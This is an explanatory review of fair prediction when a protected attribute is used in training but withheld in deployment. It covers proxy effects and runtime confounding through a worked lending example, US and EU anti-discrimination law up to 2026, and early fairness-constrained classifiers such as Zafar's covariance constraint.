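# Runtime confounders and fair prediction when the protected attribute is withheld at decision time

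## A protected attribute known in training and withheld in use

Lenders, courts and welfare agencies use statistical models to estimate how likely a person is to default on a loan, be arrested again or need help, and officials act on these estimates. Anti-discrimination law or an organisation's own policy often bars such a model from using a person's race, sex or ethnicity as an input. But the organisation may have that information for the thousands of past cases from which it built the model. Fair prediction with a withheld attribute is the problem of what to do with this information, which the organisation may use when building the model but not when applying it. The obvious option, deleting the attribute from the training data, often gives disappointing results, as some simple arithmetic shows.

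Home loans in the United States are a good example. Under *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, a lender that receives an application to buy or refinance the applicant's main home must ask for the applicant's ethnicity, race and sex. If the applicant declines to answer, the lender must fill in the form as far as it can from appearance or surname. The lender must also explain that the federal government collects the information to check for discrimination. But the decision on the loan must not depend on the answer, as Tenev (2024) of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, notes in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*. The FFIEC (2026), a council of US financial regulators, counted 4,782 institutions that reported their 2025 mortgage lending under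 the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Any of them with a few years of records could train a model on data that include race, but would then have to run the model without race.

Mortgage lenders have the protected attribute on file, but car and credit card lenders mostly don't, because the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* says a lender "shall not inquire" about race or sex, with some exceptions such as a self-test for discrimination. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2019) describes a 2013 case in which two federal agencies found that the car lender Ally Financial had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. Nobody had a record of who those borrowers were, so the CFPB estimated race from surnames and addresses, and some of the compensation cheques went to white customers. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) reviews methods for this situation, which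 have to infer the attribute or find a trusted third party that can collect it.

A lender may use age both to train a model and to make decisions with it, so age does not create the mismatch between the two stages that race does. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* allows a statistically sound credit scoring system to use age directly, provided that applicants aged 62 or over fare at least as well as younger ones.

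### Features, outcomes and blind predictors

In training, an analyst fits a model to past cases whose outcomes the lender has seen. In deployment, the lender applies the model to new applicants, whose outcomes nobody knows yet. In this lending example, the outcome Y is 1 if the borrower would default on a loan and 0 if not. The available features V are the inputs the model may use in deployment, such as income, debts and credit history. The withheld attribute Z is the protected characteristic, which is recorded with V and Y in the training data but absent in deployment. The letters V, Z and Y come from *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021; first published in 2020). Other authors write X for V, and D, S or g for Z.

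A predicted risk is an average. If 100 past borrowers had the same features v and 20 of them defaulted, the natural prediction for the next applicant with those features is 0.20. This is the conditional average E[Y | V = v], the mean of Y among people whose features equal v.

There is a precise reason to prefer it. Analysts commonly judge predictions by their mean squared error, the average of (Y − prediction)². Suppose that a share p of the people with features v default, and that the model predicts q for all of them. Their mean squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to

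p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term does not depend on the model, and the second is zero only when q = p. So the conditional average is the best prediction from V alone. By the same argument, E[Y | V, Z] is the best prediction from V and Z together, and its error is never larger than that of E[Y | V].

A blind predictor is a model whose prediction depends on V only. Morgenstern and Roth (2021), in *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation*, write the condition as h(0, x) = h(1, x) for every x, meaning that the prediction h stays the same if an applicant's group changes and the other features don't. This restricts the model's inputs in deployment but not its training data. An analyst can use Z to decide how much weight to give each feature in V, then discard Z and still have a blind predictor. Tenev describes several such models but takes no position on whether the law permits them.

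### A worked example

In an invented population of loan applicants, half are in group Z = 0 and half in group Z = 1. The lender may use one feature, credit history, which is either long (V = 1) or short (V = 0). A long history is more common in group Z = 0 (80%) than in group Z = 1 (40%).

| Credit history | Group | Share of all applicants | Risk of default if the lender grants a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
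| Long (V = 1) | Z = 0 | 40% | 0.10 |
| Short (V = 0) | Z = 0 | 10% | 0.30 |
| Long (V = 1) | Z = 1 | 20% | 0.20 |
| Short (V = 0) | Z = 1 | 30% | 0.40 |

Within each group, people with a long history have a risk 0.20 lower than those with a short one. At either length of history, members of group Z = 1 have a risk 0.10 higher than members of the other group. The example does not specify the cause of this group difference, which could well be earlier discrimination, for instance in hiring.

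Now delete Z and find the best blind prediction. Out of every 100 applicants 60 have a long history, 40 of them from group Z = 0 and 20 from group Z = 1. Their average risk is

E[Y | V = 1] = (2/3 × 0.10) + (1/3 × 0.20) = 0.133.

The other 40 have a short history, and here the mix is reversed, with 10 from group Z = 0 and 30 from group Z = 1:

E[Y | V = 0] = (1/4 × 0.30) + (3/4 × 0.40) = 0.375.

The gap between the two predictions is 0.242. Credit history accounts for only 0.20 of that, which is the difference between long and short histories within each group. The remaining 0.042 is the proxy effect, the extra weight that an available feature receives because it is correlated with the withheld attribute. The blind predictor treats a short history as evidence both about borrowing and about which group the applicant belongs to.

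Averaged over all applicants, predicting without Z increases the error only slightly. The mean squared error is 0.1631, compared with 0.1610 for a model that also uses Z and 0.1771 for one that gives every applicant the overall average risk of 0.23. The effect on individual applicants may be larger. Someone in group Z = 0 with a short history has a risk of 0.30 but receives a prediction of 0.375. A lender that accepts risks of up to one in three would therefore refuse a loan that it would have granted if it could use Z.

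The blind model understates the average risk of group Z = 1 (predicting 0.278 when the actual average is 0.32) and overstates that of group Z = 0 (0.182 against 0.14), so the proxy effect is not simply a penalty on group Z = 1. The extra weight on credit history widens the difference between the groups' average predictions from the 0.080 that history alone would produce to 0.097.

### Why deleting the attribute leaves its influence behind

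The two sums above are instances of a general identity, the law of total expectation:

E[Y | V = v] = Σ_z P(Z = z | V = v) × E[Y | V = v, Z = z].

The right-hand side averages the predictions that a model with access to Z would make for each group, weighting each by the probability that a person with features v belongs to that group. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, use the identity to show that an insurance premium calculated without gender or race still depends on how those attributes are distributed among people with given features. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes this as an inference of the protected characteristic, implicit in the definition of a price that ignores it. The averaging produces this inference even if no analyst requests it or writes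 code for it.

The identity also shows when deletion is harmless. If the outcome does not depend on Z once V is known, the group-specific predictions coincide and the weights make no difference. If V carries no information about Z, the weights are the same at every v, and no feature acts as a proxy for the group. In the example, the gap would be exactly 0.20 if long histories were equally common in both groups. But if V reveals Z completely, each weight is 0 or 1, and the blind predictor reproduces the forbidden model exactly.

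Economists call this mechanism omitted variable bias. When an analysis leaves out a factor that affects the outcome, an included variable correlated with that factor picks up part of its effect (*Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, 2018). *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) traces this account of proxies back to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) uses the term "proxy effects" and gives postal codes and credit scores as examples of contentious variables.

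"Proxy" on its own has a looser meaning. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) applies it to any feature that correlates with a protected attribute, such as a name on a CV, and to combinations of features, such as a browsing history. The credit history in the example is a proxy by that standard, and a cautious lender might drop it. But 0.20 of its 0.242 is unrelated to group membership, and the lender would lose that part too.

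In real mortgage data, other features carry a good deal of information about race and can act as proxies for it. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) compares 82,721 white and 6,744 Black applicants for home-purchase loans in New York State in 2022. Average income was $204,500 for white applicants and $143,600 for Black applicants. Loans averaged 79.0% of the property's value for white applicants and 86.7% for Black applicants. The two groups differed most in neighbourhood, with minorities making up 27.2% of the population in the average white applicant's census tract and 57.7% in the average Black applicant's.

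Tenev tested whether a model would exploit it, using 2,067,993 US mortgage applications from 2018, in which 7.2% of the applicants were Hispanic or Latino. Tenev added artificial bias against those applicants to the recorded approval decisions, then trained XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, to predict the decisions from standard underwriting variables without ethnicity. The model still reproduced the bias. Y is a loan officer's decision here and default in the worked example, but the arithmetic is the same. Simulating the bias is a limitation, but Tenev did so deliberately, so that the decisions without the bias would be known. Tenev adds that the result may not hold in every case, because some models are too rigid to tell the groups apart and some groups differ too little in the other variables.

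Results from other fields are similarly mixed. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested removing the protected attribute in four public-policy tasks. Removal reduced disparities somewhat in two education tasks but did not eliminate them, and it made the model moderately less precise in one of the two. It changed nothing in a housing-safety task. In a task concerning the mental health of jail inmates, removing race made the models slightly less fair on average.

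In the worked example, credit history has the same meaning in both groups. Deleting the protected attribute can do harm in another way when a feature's meaning differs between groups. Morgenstern and Roth construct a case in which a yes-or-no feature matches the outcome perfectly in the majority, two thirds of the population, and is perfectly reversed in the minority. A classifier that knows the group makes no errors. The most accurate classifier without that information follows the majority pattern, so it is wrong about every member of the minority. It is right about everyone in the majority, but so is the classifier that knows the group, so the majority gains nothing from the deletion.

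### Two standards of fairness

Much of the research requires a blind predictor to meet other criteria besides accuracy, and two are very common. Demographic parity requires the rate of favourable decisions, or the distribution of predictions, to be the same in every group. Equal error rates require people with the same true outcome to be equally likely to receive a wrong decision, whichever group they belong to.

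The best blind prediction in the example fails both. A lender that uses it and accepts default risks of up to one in three approves every applicant with a long history and no one else, so it approves 80% of group Z = 0 and 40% of group Z = 1. Among applicants who would have repaid, it refuses 16% in group Z = 0 and 53% in group Z = 1. Among those who would have defaulted, it approves 57% in group Z = 0 and 25% in group Z = 1. Reducing the proxy effect would not by itself fix these disparities, because any rule that approves applicants with long histories and refuses those with short ones produces the same figures, whatever weight the model puts on V.

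### When the attribute also shaped past decisions

The calculations so far averaged over all applicants, but a real lender sees defaults only on the loans it granted. Suppose that past loan officers approved applicants from group Z = 0 more readily than others with the same credit history. At each length of history, the granted loans then contain a larger share of group Z = 0, the lower-risk group, than the applicant pool does. A model trained on those loans without Z will therefore underestimate applicants' risk. This error is separate from the proxy effect, and more data of the same kind will not remove it.

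Coston and colleagues call it runtime confounding when an attribute influenced both the past decision and the outcome, and is recorded in the training data but unavailable to the model in deployment. Coston (2021), in a plain-language account of the work, gives race and gender as examples of factors that may be too sensitive to use for prediction. In child welfare, the call workers who decide which reports of abuse to investigate may have relied on race without saying so, but an agency could not permissibly include race in a model that advises them.

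A withheld attribute is a runtime confounder only if it also influenced past decisions. If the loan officers had considered credit history and nothing else related to Z or to default, the mix of groups among granted loans would match the mix among applicants at each length of history, and the best blind predictions would still be 0.133 and 0.375.

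## The laws that withhold the attribute, 1974 to 2026

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from using race in their credit models. Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Regulation B, which implements the Act, applies the ban to statistical models. Under its official commentary, "no other prohibited basis" besides age "may be used as a variable" in a credit scoring system. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), changed much else but left that wording in force.

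Regulation B doesn't directly settle whether the ban extends to training. Its wording concerns the variables in the finished system, and a blind predictor has no race variable even if an analyst used race to train it. But under another comment, a lender judging creditworthiness may not consider information that it may collect only for a self-test. A car lender, which doesn't normally record race, would therefore have trouble defending a model trained on answers it had collected to check itself for discrimination. A mortgage lender, which has to record race anyway, would probably find a model trained on race easier to defend.

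### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Giving a model an applicant's race as an input is one of the clearest examples. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without justification, regardless of intent.

The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they were related to job performance. The Court held that this violated Title VII even if the company did not intend to discriminate.

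For credit, regulators wrote the same idea into Regulation B as the "effects test". *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, dates this to 1977. A practice was open to challenge if it had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. The lender could defend it by showing a legitimate business need, unless the lender could reasonably have met that need just as well by means with a less disparate impact.

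The lender in the worked example treats no one differently because of Z, yet it approves 80% of group Z = 0 and 40% of group Z = 1. A gap that size can lead to a disparate-impact case, in which the parties would then argue about whether another rule could predict default equally well and refuse fewer people in group Z = 1. The simplest way to narrow the gap is to approve riskier applicants from group Z = 1 than from group Z = 0, but that is disparate treatment.

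The ban on disparate treatment keeps Z out of the decision, but liability for disparate impact makes it risky to build the model without ever looking at Z, because a lender can't search for a less disparate model if it can't measure the disparity. Training with Z and then running the model without it is an attempt to satisfy both demands.

### What Ricci and the Harvard case add

Employers face the same pair of demands, which conflicted in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams to 118 firefighters, and no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. A group of firefighters who had done well, nearly all of them white, then sued for disparate treatment. The Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four. The majority held that an employer may take such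 a step only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

The majority opinion also left employers free to consider race while designing a test, in order to give everyone a fair opportunity. This is probably the more important part of the ruling for predictive models. A developer who compares candidate models by group before anyone has applied is in much the same position as an employer designing an exam, while one who discards a ranking after seeing who came top is closer to New Haven's position. Since 1991, Title VII has also explicitly banned adjusting the scores or cut-offs of employment tests by race or sex. This rules out group-specific corrections to a hiring score, but it is less clear whether it covers the choice of weights during training.

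The Constitution also constrains courts and welfare agencies. Its Equal Protection Clause binds governments, not private banks, and a government that classifies people by race must show that doing so is necessary for a compelling purpose. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court found that two universities' admissions programmes failed that standard. (Harvard is private, but it accepts federal money, which comes with a similar requirement.) Both universities had weighed the race of individual applicants, which in this report's terms means they used Z at decision time.

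The ruling did not directly address neutral criteria that an official picks with race in mind. A federal appeals court had considered such criteria a month earlier in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. A selective public high school in Virginia had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for pupils from each middle school, partly to make its intake more diverse. The share of offers to Asian American applicants fell from about 73% to 54%. The appeals court upheld the policy, and in 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, over a dissent by Justices Alito and Thomas.

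The law restricts the use of sex less than the use of race. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score that used the defendant's gender, reasoning that including gender made the score more accurate.

### The dispute over training-time use

The legal scholar Pauline Kim makes the fullest case that training with race can be lawful, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). Other scholars, including Jason Bent, Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, had already defended such models under the Supreme Court's affirmative action cases. Kim would instead start by asking whether the model discriminates at all. In Kim's view, anyone who invokes affirmative action concedes that it does, and must then justify the discrimination under a special exception that is hard to establish.

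US law has never banned every use of information about race. Governments collect racial statistics, police circulate descriptions of suspects, and courts have let employers try to attract a more diverse pool of applicants. Courts apply close scrutiny when a use of race amounts to disparate treatment or a racial classification. Kim argues that fixing unrepresentative data or redefining the outcome a model predicts doesn't sort individuals by race, even if the developer did it because of a racial disparity. Kim treats giving the model race at prediction time as a separate and harder question, but thinks it can sometimes be defended.

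Kim also argues that nobody loses anything they were entitled to. Developers make many choices in building a model, and several models may perform equally well but make different predictions about the same person. Because no single model is correct, a rejected applicant can't claim that the correct model would have accepted them.

The opposing view is that choosing a model with race in mind is race-conscious even if the model does not use race when it runs. The CFPB takes roughly this position in its 2026 rule, though the rule targets disparate-impact liability and not any particular training method. The CFPB reasons that lenders have to analyse their results by group to avoid liability and may then change a policy because of what they find, which in some cases amounts to deliberately balancing outcomes by race. The agency cites Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which described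 disparate-impact law as placing "a racial thumb on the scales". It presents this as a serious constitutional concern but does not claim that a court has settled the point.

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose that the lender in the worked example sets interest rates by predicted risk and uses Z in training to remove the proxy effect. Its blind model now predicts 0.15 for a long credit history and 0.35 for a short one, instead of 0.133 and 0.375. Any two applicants with the same credit history still pay the same rate, regardless of group, so on Kim's view nobody has suffered disparate treatment. But applicants with long histories now pay a little more, two thirds of them are in group Z = 0, and the lender made the change after looking at Z.

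The lender's purpose then matters a good deal. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a policy is intentionally discriminatory if officials chose it because of its harm to a group, and not merely in spite of that harm. A lender that removes the proxy effect so that credit history is weighted by its own predictive value has a respectable defense under that test, and a stronger one than a lender that keeps adjusting its model until approval rates match a target. Researchers have proposed methods of both kinds. Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie's proposal to include race when estimating the model and then average over it when making predictions removes proxy effects, while training a model for demographic parity is closer to adjusting it to meet a target.

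Kim's point about the missing baseline is the weaker part of the argument. Once a developer has fixed the outcome, the features and the population, there is a single best blind prediction, E[Y | V]. Nobody knows it exactly, and developers choose the outcome and the features, so Kim is right that in practice many models perform about equally well. But if a developer knowingly gives up accuracy to reduce a disparity, a rejected applicant can point to the more accurate model that the developer passed over. No US court appears to have ruled on a model trained with race and run without it.

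### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The federal government has meanwhile been rolling back disparate-impact liability, the part of the law that made lenders look at Z. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to eliminate this liability as far as they can. That November the CFPB proposed removing it from Regulation B. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It published the final rule on April 22, 2026, and the rule took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

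Regulation B now states that the effects test does not apply under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA bars discrimination "on the basis of" race but lacks the kind of phrase the Supreme Court has treated as a sign that Congress cared about effects. Title VII, for example, covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home.

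Opponents point to a 1976 report in which a Senate committee cited *Griggs* and expected courts to look at the effects of lenders' practices. They also note that ECOA makes punitive damages depend partly on whether a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not. Their best argument is probably *Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, including its section on home loans. That section has no wording about effects of its own and reads much like ECOA. The CFPB answers that the Court barely explained this part of its decision, and that the section's exemption for property appraisers would be pointless if only intentional discrimination counted. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes it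 as unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading.

The new commentary keeps one limit on neutral criteria. A lender breaks the law if the criteria work as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of it. Because the wording includes "advantaging", the limit could apply to a lender that used Z in training to pick features that help a minority group, as well as to one that picked features to keep that group out.

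Another change removes one of the few lawful ways a lender could use Z in the decision itself. Under a special purpose credit program, a lender could reserve loans for a group that would otherwise struggle to get credit, and could ask applicants whether they belonged to it. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for such a program. In August, seven federal agencies also withdrew their 2022 guidance encouraging these programs (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

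Enforcement has changed in the same way. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices many nonbank lenders, ended its own disparate-impact enforcement by early August.

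### Lawsuits in both directions

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs filed the first in Washington on May 27, 2026. The plaintiffs include two companies, the software developer SolasAI and BLDS, which does statistical analysis for banks and other clients (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second in Massachusetts on October 29. It challenges the rule's end to disparate-impact liability, its limits on special purpose programs and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The first case was still pending when the second was filed, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over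 Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the second as widening the fight.

New Jersey, by contrast, adopted its own disparate-impact rule in December 2025, covering areas including home lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026, and *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the complaint. The association objects that a challenger could rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and would not have to show that a gap was large or statistically meaningful. The lender would also have to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The association argues that lenders' safest response would be to make race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. No judge had ruled when the suit was reported. Other states are also keeping the doctrine. *NFHA Commends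 State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on September 17 affirming that civil rights protections in lending and other fields remain enforceable.

A mortgage lender still has a legal reason to train with Z, though a weaker one than before. The Fair Housing Act still applies to home loans, and no agency can repeal *Inclusive Communities*. Private plaintiffs and states can bring claims even if federal regulators won't. A credit card company faces less legal risk, because the Fair Housing Act mostly doesn't apply to it and ECOA was the main federal basis for disparate-impact claims against it. It could still face claims under state law, or under ECOA if a court rejects the CFPB's reading.

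Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance, and that they may still evaluate how their policies affect different groups. The agency declined to put either assurance in the rule, reasoning that the first would need guidance too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to advise on other laws. A cautious legal department might conclude that it is safer to do neither.

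None of this affects the statistical reasons for training with Z, which hold whether or not anyone can sue over disparate impact.

### Europe: gender in insurance and the AI Act

European law also separates direct from indirect discrimination, but its rules for insurance distinguish more clearly between using an attribute and letting it affect a person's price. A 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women required that sex not lead to differences in individuals' premiums and benefits, but it let member states exempt insurers that had sound statistics showing that sex mattered to the risk. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged the exemption, and on March 1, 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down, effective December 21, 2012.

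Under guidelines that the European Commission issued after the ruling, insurers may still collect gender and use it in aggregate calculations, as long as this doesn't make individuals' premiums differ. They may also use factors that correlate with gender if these are true risk factors in their own right. The Commission's example was engine size, which can still affect the price of car insurance even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. This comes close to the distinction between a feature's own weight and its proxy effect, but the guidelines give no method for telling how much of the weight on engine size reflects the driver's sex rather than the engine.

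The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data on race, ethnic origin, health, religion and some other sensitive matters. Article 10(5) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include most models that judge people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. They may process such data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The developer must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must then restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias and record why it needed them.

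The exception covers correction as well as detection, so it seems to allow developers to use ethnicity in training, which no US statute explicitly allows. Sex and age are not on the list of sensitive categories, so developers don't need the exception to use them, only an ordinary legal basis under the privacy law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a, which would extend the permission to organisations that use AI systems as well as those that develop them, and to systems outside the high-risk category.

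## 2008 to 2018: blind classifiers trained for parity, and the case against them

From 2008, computer scientists developed methods that use Z in training to equalise groups' results but produce a blind classifier, which does not use Z to make decisions. Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley named these methods disparate learning processes in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018), which argues against them. Most of the methods aim at demographic parity, which here means that groups have equal selection rates (the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision).

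### From screening rules to repairing the data

This line of work starts with *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008). Analysts at the time often extracted if-then rules from past records, such as "applicants from this neighbourhood are bad credit risks". The paper showed that such rules can still discriminate after every protected attribute is removed, because a harmless-looking rule can single out a group when combined with background knowledge such as census data.

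Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini give an invented example in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, an extended version of that paper. A lender puts 25% of its New York applicants in the bad-credit class, but 95% of those from one postal area, where 80% of people are Black. Only 5 of every 100 people there are outside the bad class, so even if all 5 are Black, 75 of the 80 Black residents are in it. That is 94%, more than 3.7 times the city rate. The analyst can calculate this without seeing anyone's race. The analyst sets a limit on this ratio in advance and flags any rule that exceeds it.

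The search can turn up very small groups. *Discrimination Discovery*, a set of lecture slides from the German research institute MPI-SWS, applies the method to 1,000 bank customers. Of those who wanted a loan for a used car, 17% were refused, compared with 100% of the women among them who were over 52 and were or had been married. The dataset can't contain many such women, so the roughly sixfold difference could easily be due to chance.

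This was mostly a way to find discrimination. The same three researchers turned to correcting it in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009), which adjusts the confidence that a rule-based classifier attaches to discriminatory rules. Z there acts as a filter on an already trained model.

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, repaired the training data instead. One of their techniques, "massaging", changes some of the recorded outcomes. In their example, an employer accepted four of five men and two of five women, a gap of 40 percentage points. A preliminary model ranks the applicants, and the analyst relabels the highest-ranked rejected woman as accepted and the lowest-ranked accepted man as rejected. The number of such pairs to relabel is the gap times the sizes of the two groups, divided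 by the total, which here is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. Relabeling that pair leaves three acceptances in each group.

Another technique, "reweighing", keeps the recorded outcomes but gives some records more weight than others. Half of the ten applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so if sex and acceptance were unrelated, accepted women would make up 30% of the data. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5, while each accepted man gets 0.75. The analyst then trains an ordinary classifier on the reweighted data. That classifier may still select the two groups at different rates, because the features in V still differ between them.

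Kamiran and Calders called classifiers with a separate cut-off for each group "top-lines", which their own methods could approach but not beat. They ruled these classifiers out because a company might be legally liable for using the protected attribute in its decisions, and because it seemed contradictory to use the attribute to make decisions independent of it. So they had published the main technical objection to blind methods seven years before Lipton and colleagues did.

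Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, add a penalty to the training objective for dependence between the model's predictions and Z. The penalty is a multiple of their mutual information, which is zero when the two are independent. They motivate this with census data in which the share of people with a high income was 0.19 higher among men than among women. A standard classifier predicted a gap of 0.34 when trained with gender and 0.28 when trained without it, so it exaggerated the difference in both cases. Their own model isn't blind, because it fits separate weights for men and women and needs a person's gender to make a prediction.

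### Zafar's covariance constraint

In *Fairness Constraints* (2015, final version 2017), Zafar, Valera and colleagues wanted a classifier that avoided both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Their classifiers give each person a score and select everyone whose score is zero or more. In the simplest case, the score is θᵀv, a weighted sum of the person's features v with weights θ. The score measures how far the person is from the boundary between selection and rejection, and on which side.

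The fairness target came from a rule of thumb used by US employment regulators, under which the lower group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the higher group's. This ratio is hard to require directly during training because a selection rate changes only when somebody crosses the decision boundary. A small change in the model's weights usually leaves the rate the same, but sometimes makes it jump. Training algorithms improve a model by following gradual changes, so they handle such a requirement badly and may settle on a poor solution.

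Zafar and colleagues therefore constrain the covariance between Z and the score, which changes smoothly with the weights. They minimise the usual training loss L(θ) subject to

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ_i (z_i − z̄) θᵀv_i ≤ c,

where N is the number of people in the training data, z_i is person i's group and z̄ is the average of z. The expression in the middle is linear in θ, so for standard models such as logistic regression the whole problem stays convex, which means that a solver can find the best solution reliably. A smaller c pushes the selection rates closer together and usually costs more accuracy. Z appears only in the constraint, so the finished classifier needs nothing but V.

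With two groups, a little algebra turns the covariance into

z̄(1 − z̄) × (average score in group Z = 1 − average score in group Z = 0).

The constraint limits the gap between the groups' average scores, whereas parity requires the same share of each group to score above zero. When the averages are close, the shares usually are too, but not always. If four people in one group score −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four in the other score 3, −1, −1 and −1, both averages are zero and so is the covariance, yet the classifier selects 75% of the first group and 25% of the second. Zafar and colleagues concede that they had "only empirically observed" the link between their measure and the selection ratio.

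They tested the link on 45,222 census records, predicting whether income exceeded $50,000 and comparing women with men, and on 41,188 records from a bank's marketing campaign, comparing age bands. It held well. As they tightened the constraint, the groups' selection rates converged with a fairly small loss of accuracy. Their classifiers did about as well as the one from Kamishima and colleagues, which had the advantage of access to Z at decision time. One of Kamiran and Calders's methods, which duplicates or drops records close to the boundary, never reached the 80% ratio.

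To close the gap on the census data, the classifiers moved men out of the selected group and women into it. On the bank data, they only removed people from the favoured group, because that reduced accuracy the least. A lender that did the same would refuse more applicants without granting anyone an extra loan. Zafar and colleagues offered a variant that makes the covariance as small as possible while keeping chosen people from being newly rejected, but it was less accurate at the same selection ratio.

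### Why separate cut-offs are more accurate

Lipton and colleagues compare blind methods of this kind with a simple alternative that uses Z at decision time. A model estimates each person's risk from both V and Z, and the decision-maker applies a different cut-off to each group. They prove that no other rule with the same selection rates is more accurate. The result is close to a theorem in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017).

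Write r for a person's risk of default given V and Z, and a for the probability that the lender approves that person. A decision is correct if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. The expected share of correct decisions is therefore

E[a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r] = E[r] + E[a] − 2E[ar].

The first term is the overall default rate, which the lender's rule can't change. The second is the overall approval rate, which is fixed once both groups' approval rates are fixed. That leaves E[ar], the expected share of applicants who get a loan and default on it. The most accurate rule minimizes this share, and since each group's approval rate is fixed separately, the lender can solve the problem one group at a time.

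In group z, let t_z be the cut-off at which approving everyone with a lower risk produces the required approval rate, with a lottery among people exactly at t_z if necessary. Call this rule a*, and let a be any other rule with the same approval rate in that group. Then for every applicant

(a − a*)(r − t_z) ≥ 0.

Below the cut-off a* is 1, so neither bracket can be positive. Above it a* is 0, so neither can be negative. Averaging over the group gives

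E[ar | Z = z] − E[a*r | Z = z] ≥ t_z × (E[a | Z = z] − E[a* | Z = z]) = 0,

because the two rules approve the same share of the group. So the other rule lends to at least as many people who default. Put less formally, a rule that isn't a cut-off refuses somebody with a lower risk than another member of the same group whom it approves, and swapping the two would make it more accurate.

The proof also covers blind rules, because a blind rule is one where a is the same in both groups at each v. A blind rule can do as well as the separate cut-offs but no better, and it does as well only if it also approves the lowest-risk members of each group. It generally does not do so when people from both groups share the same features and the two cut-offs would lead to different decisions about them.

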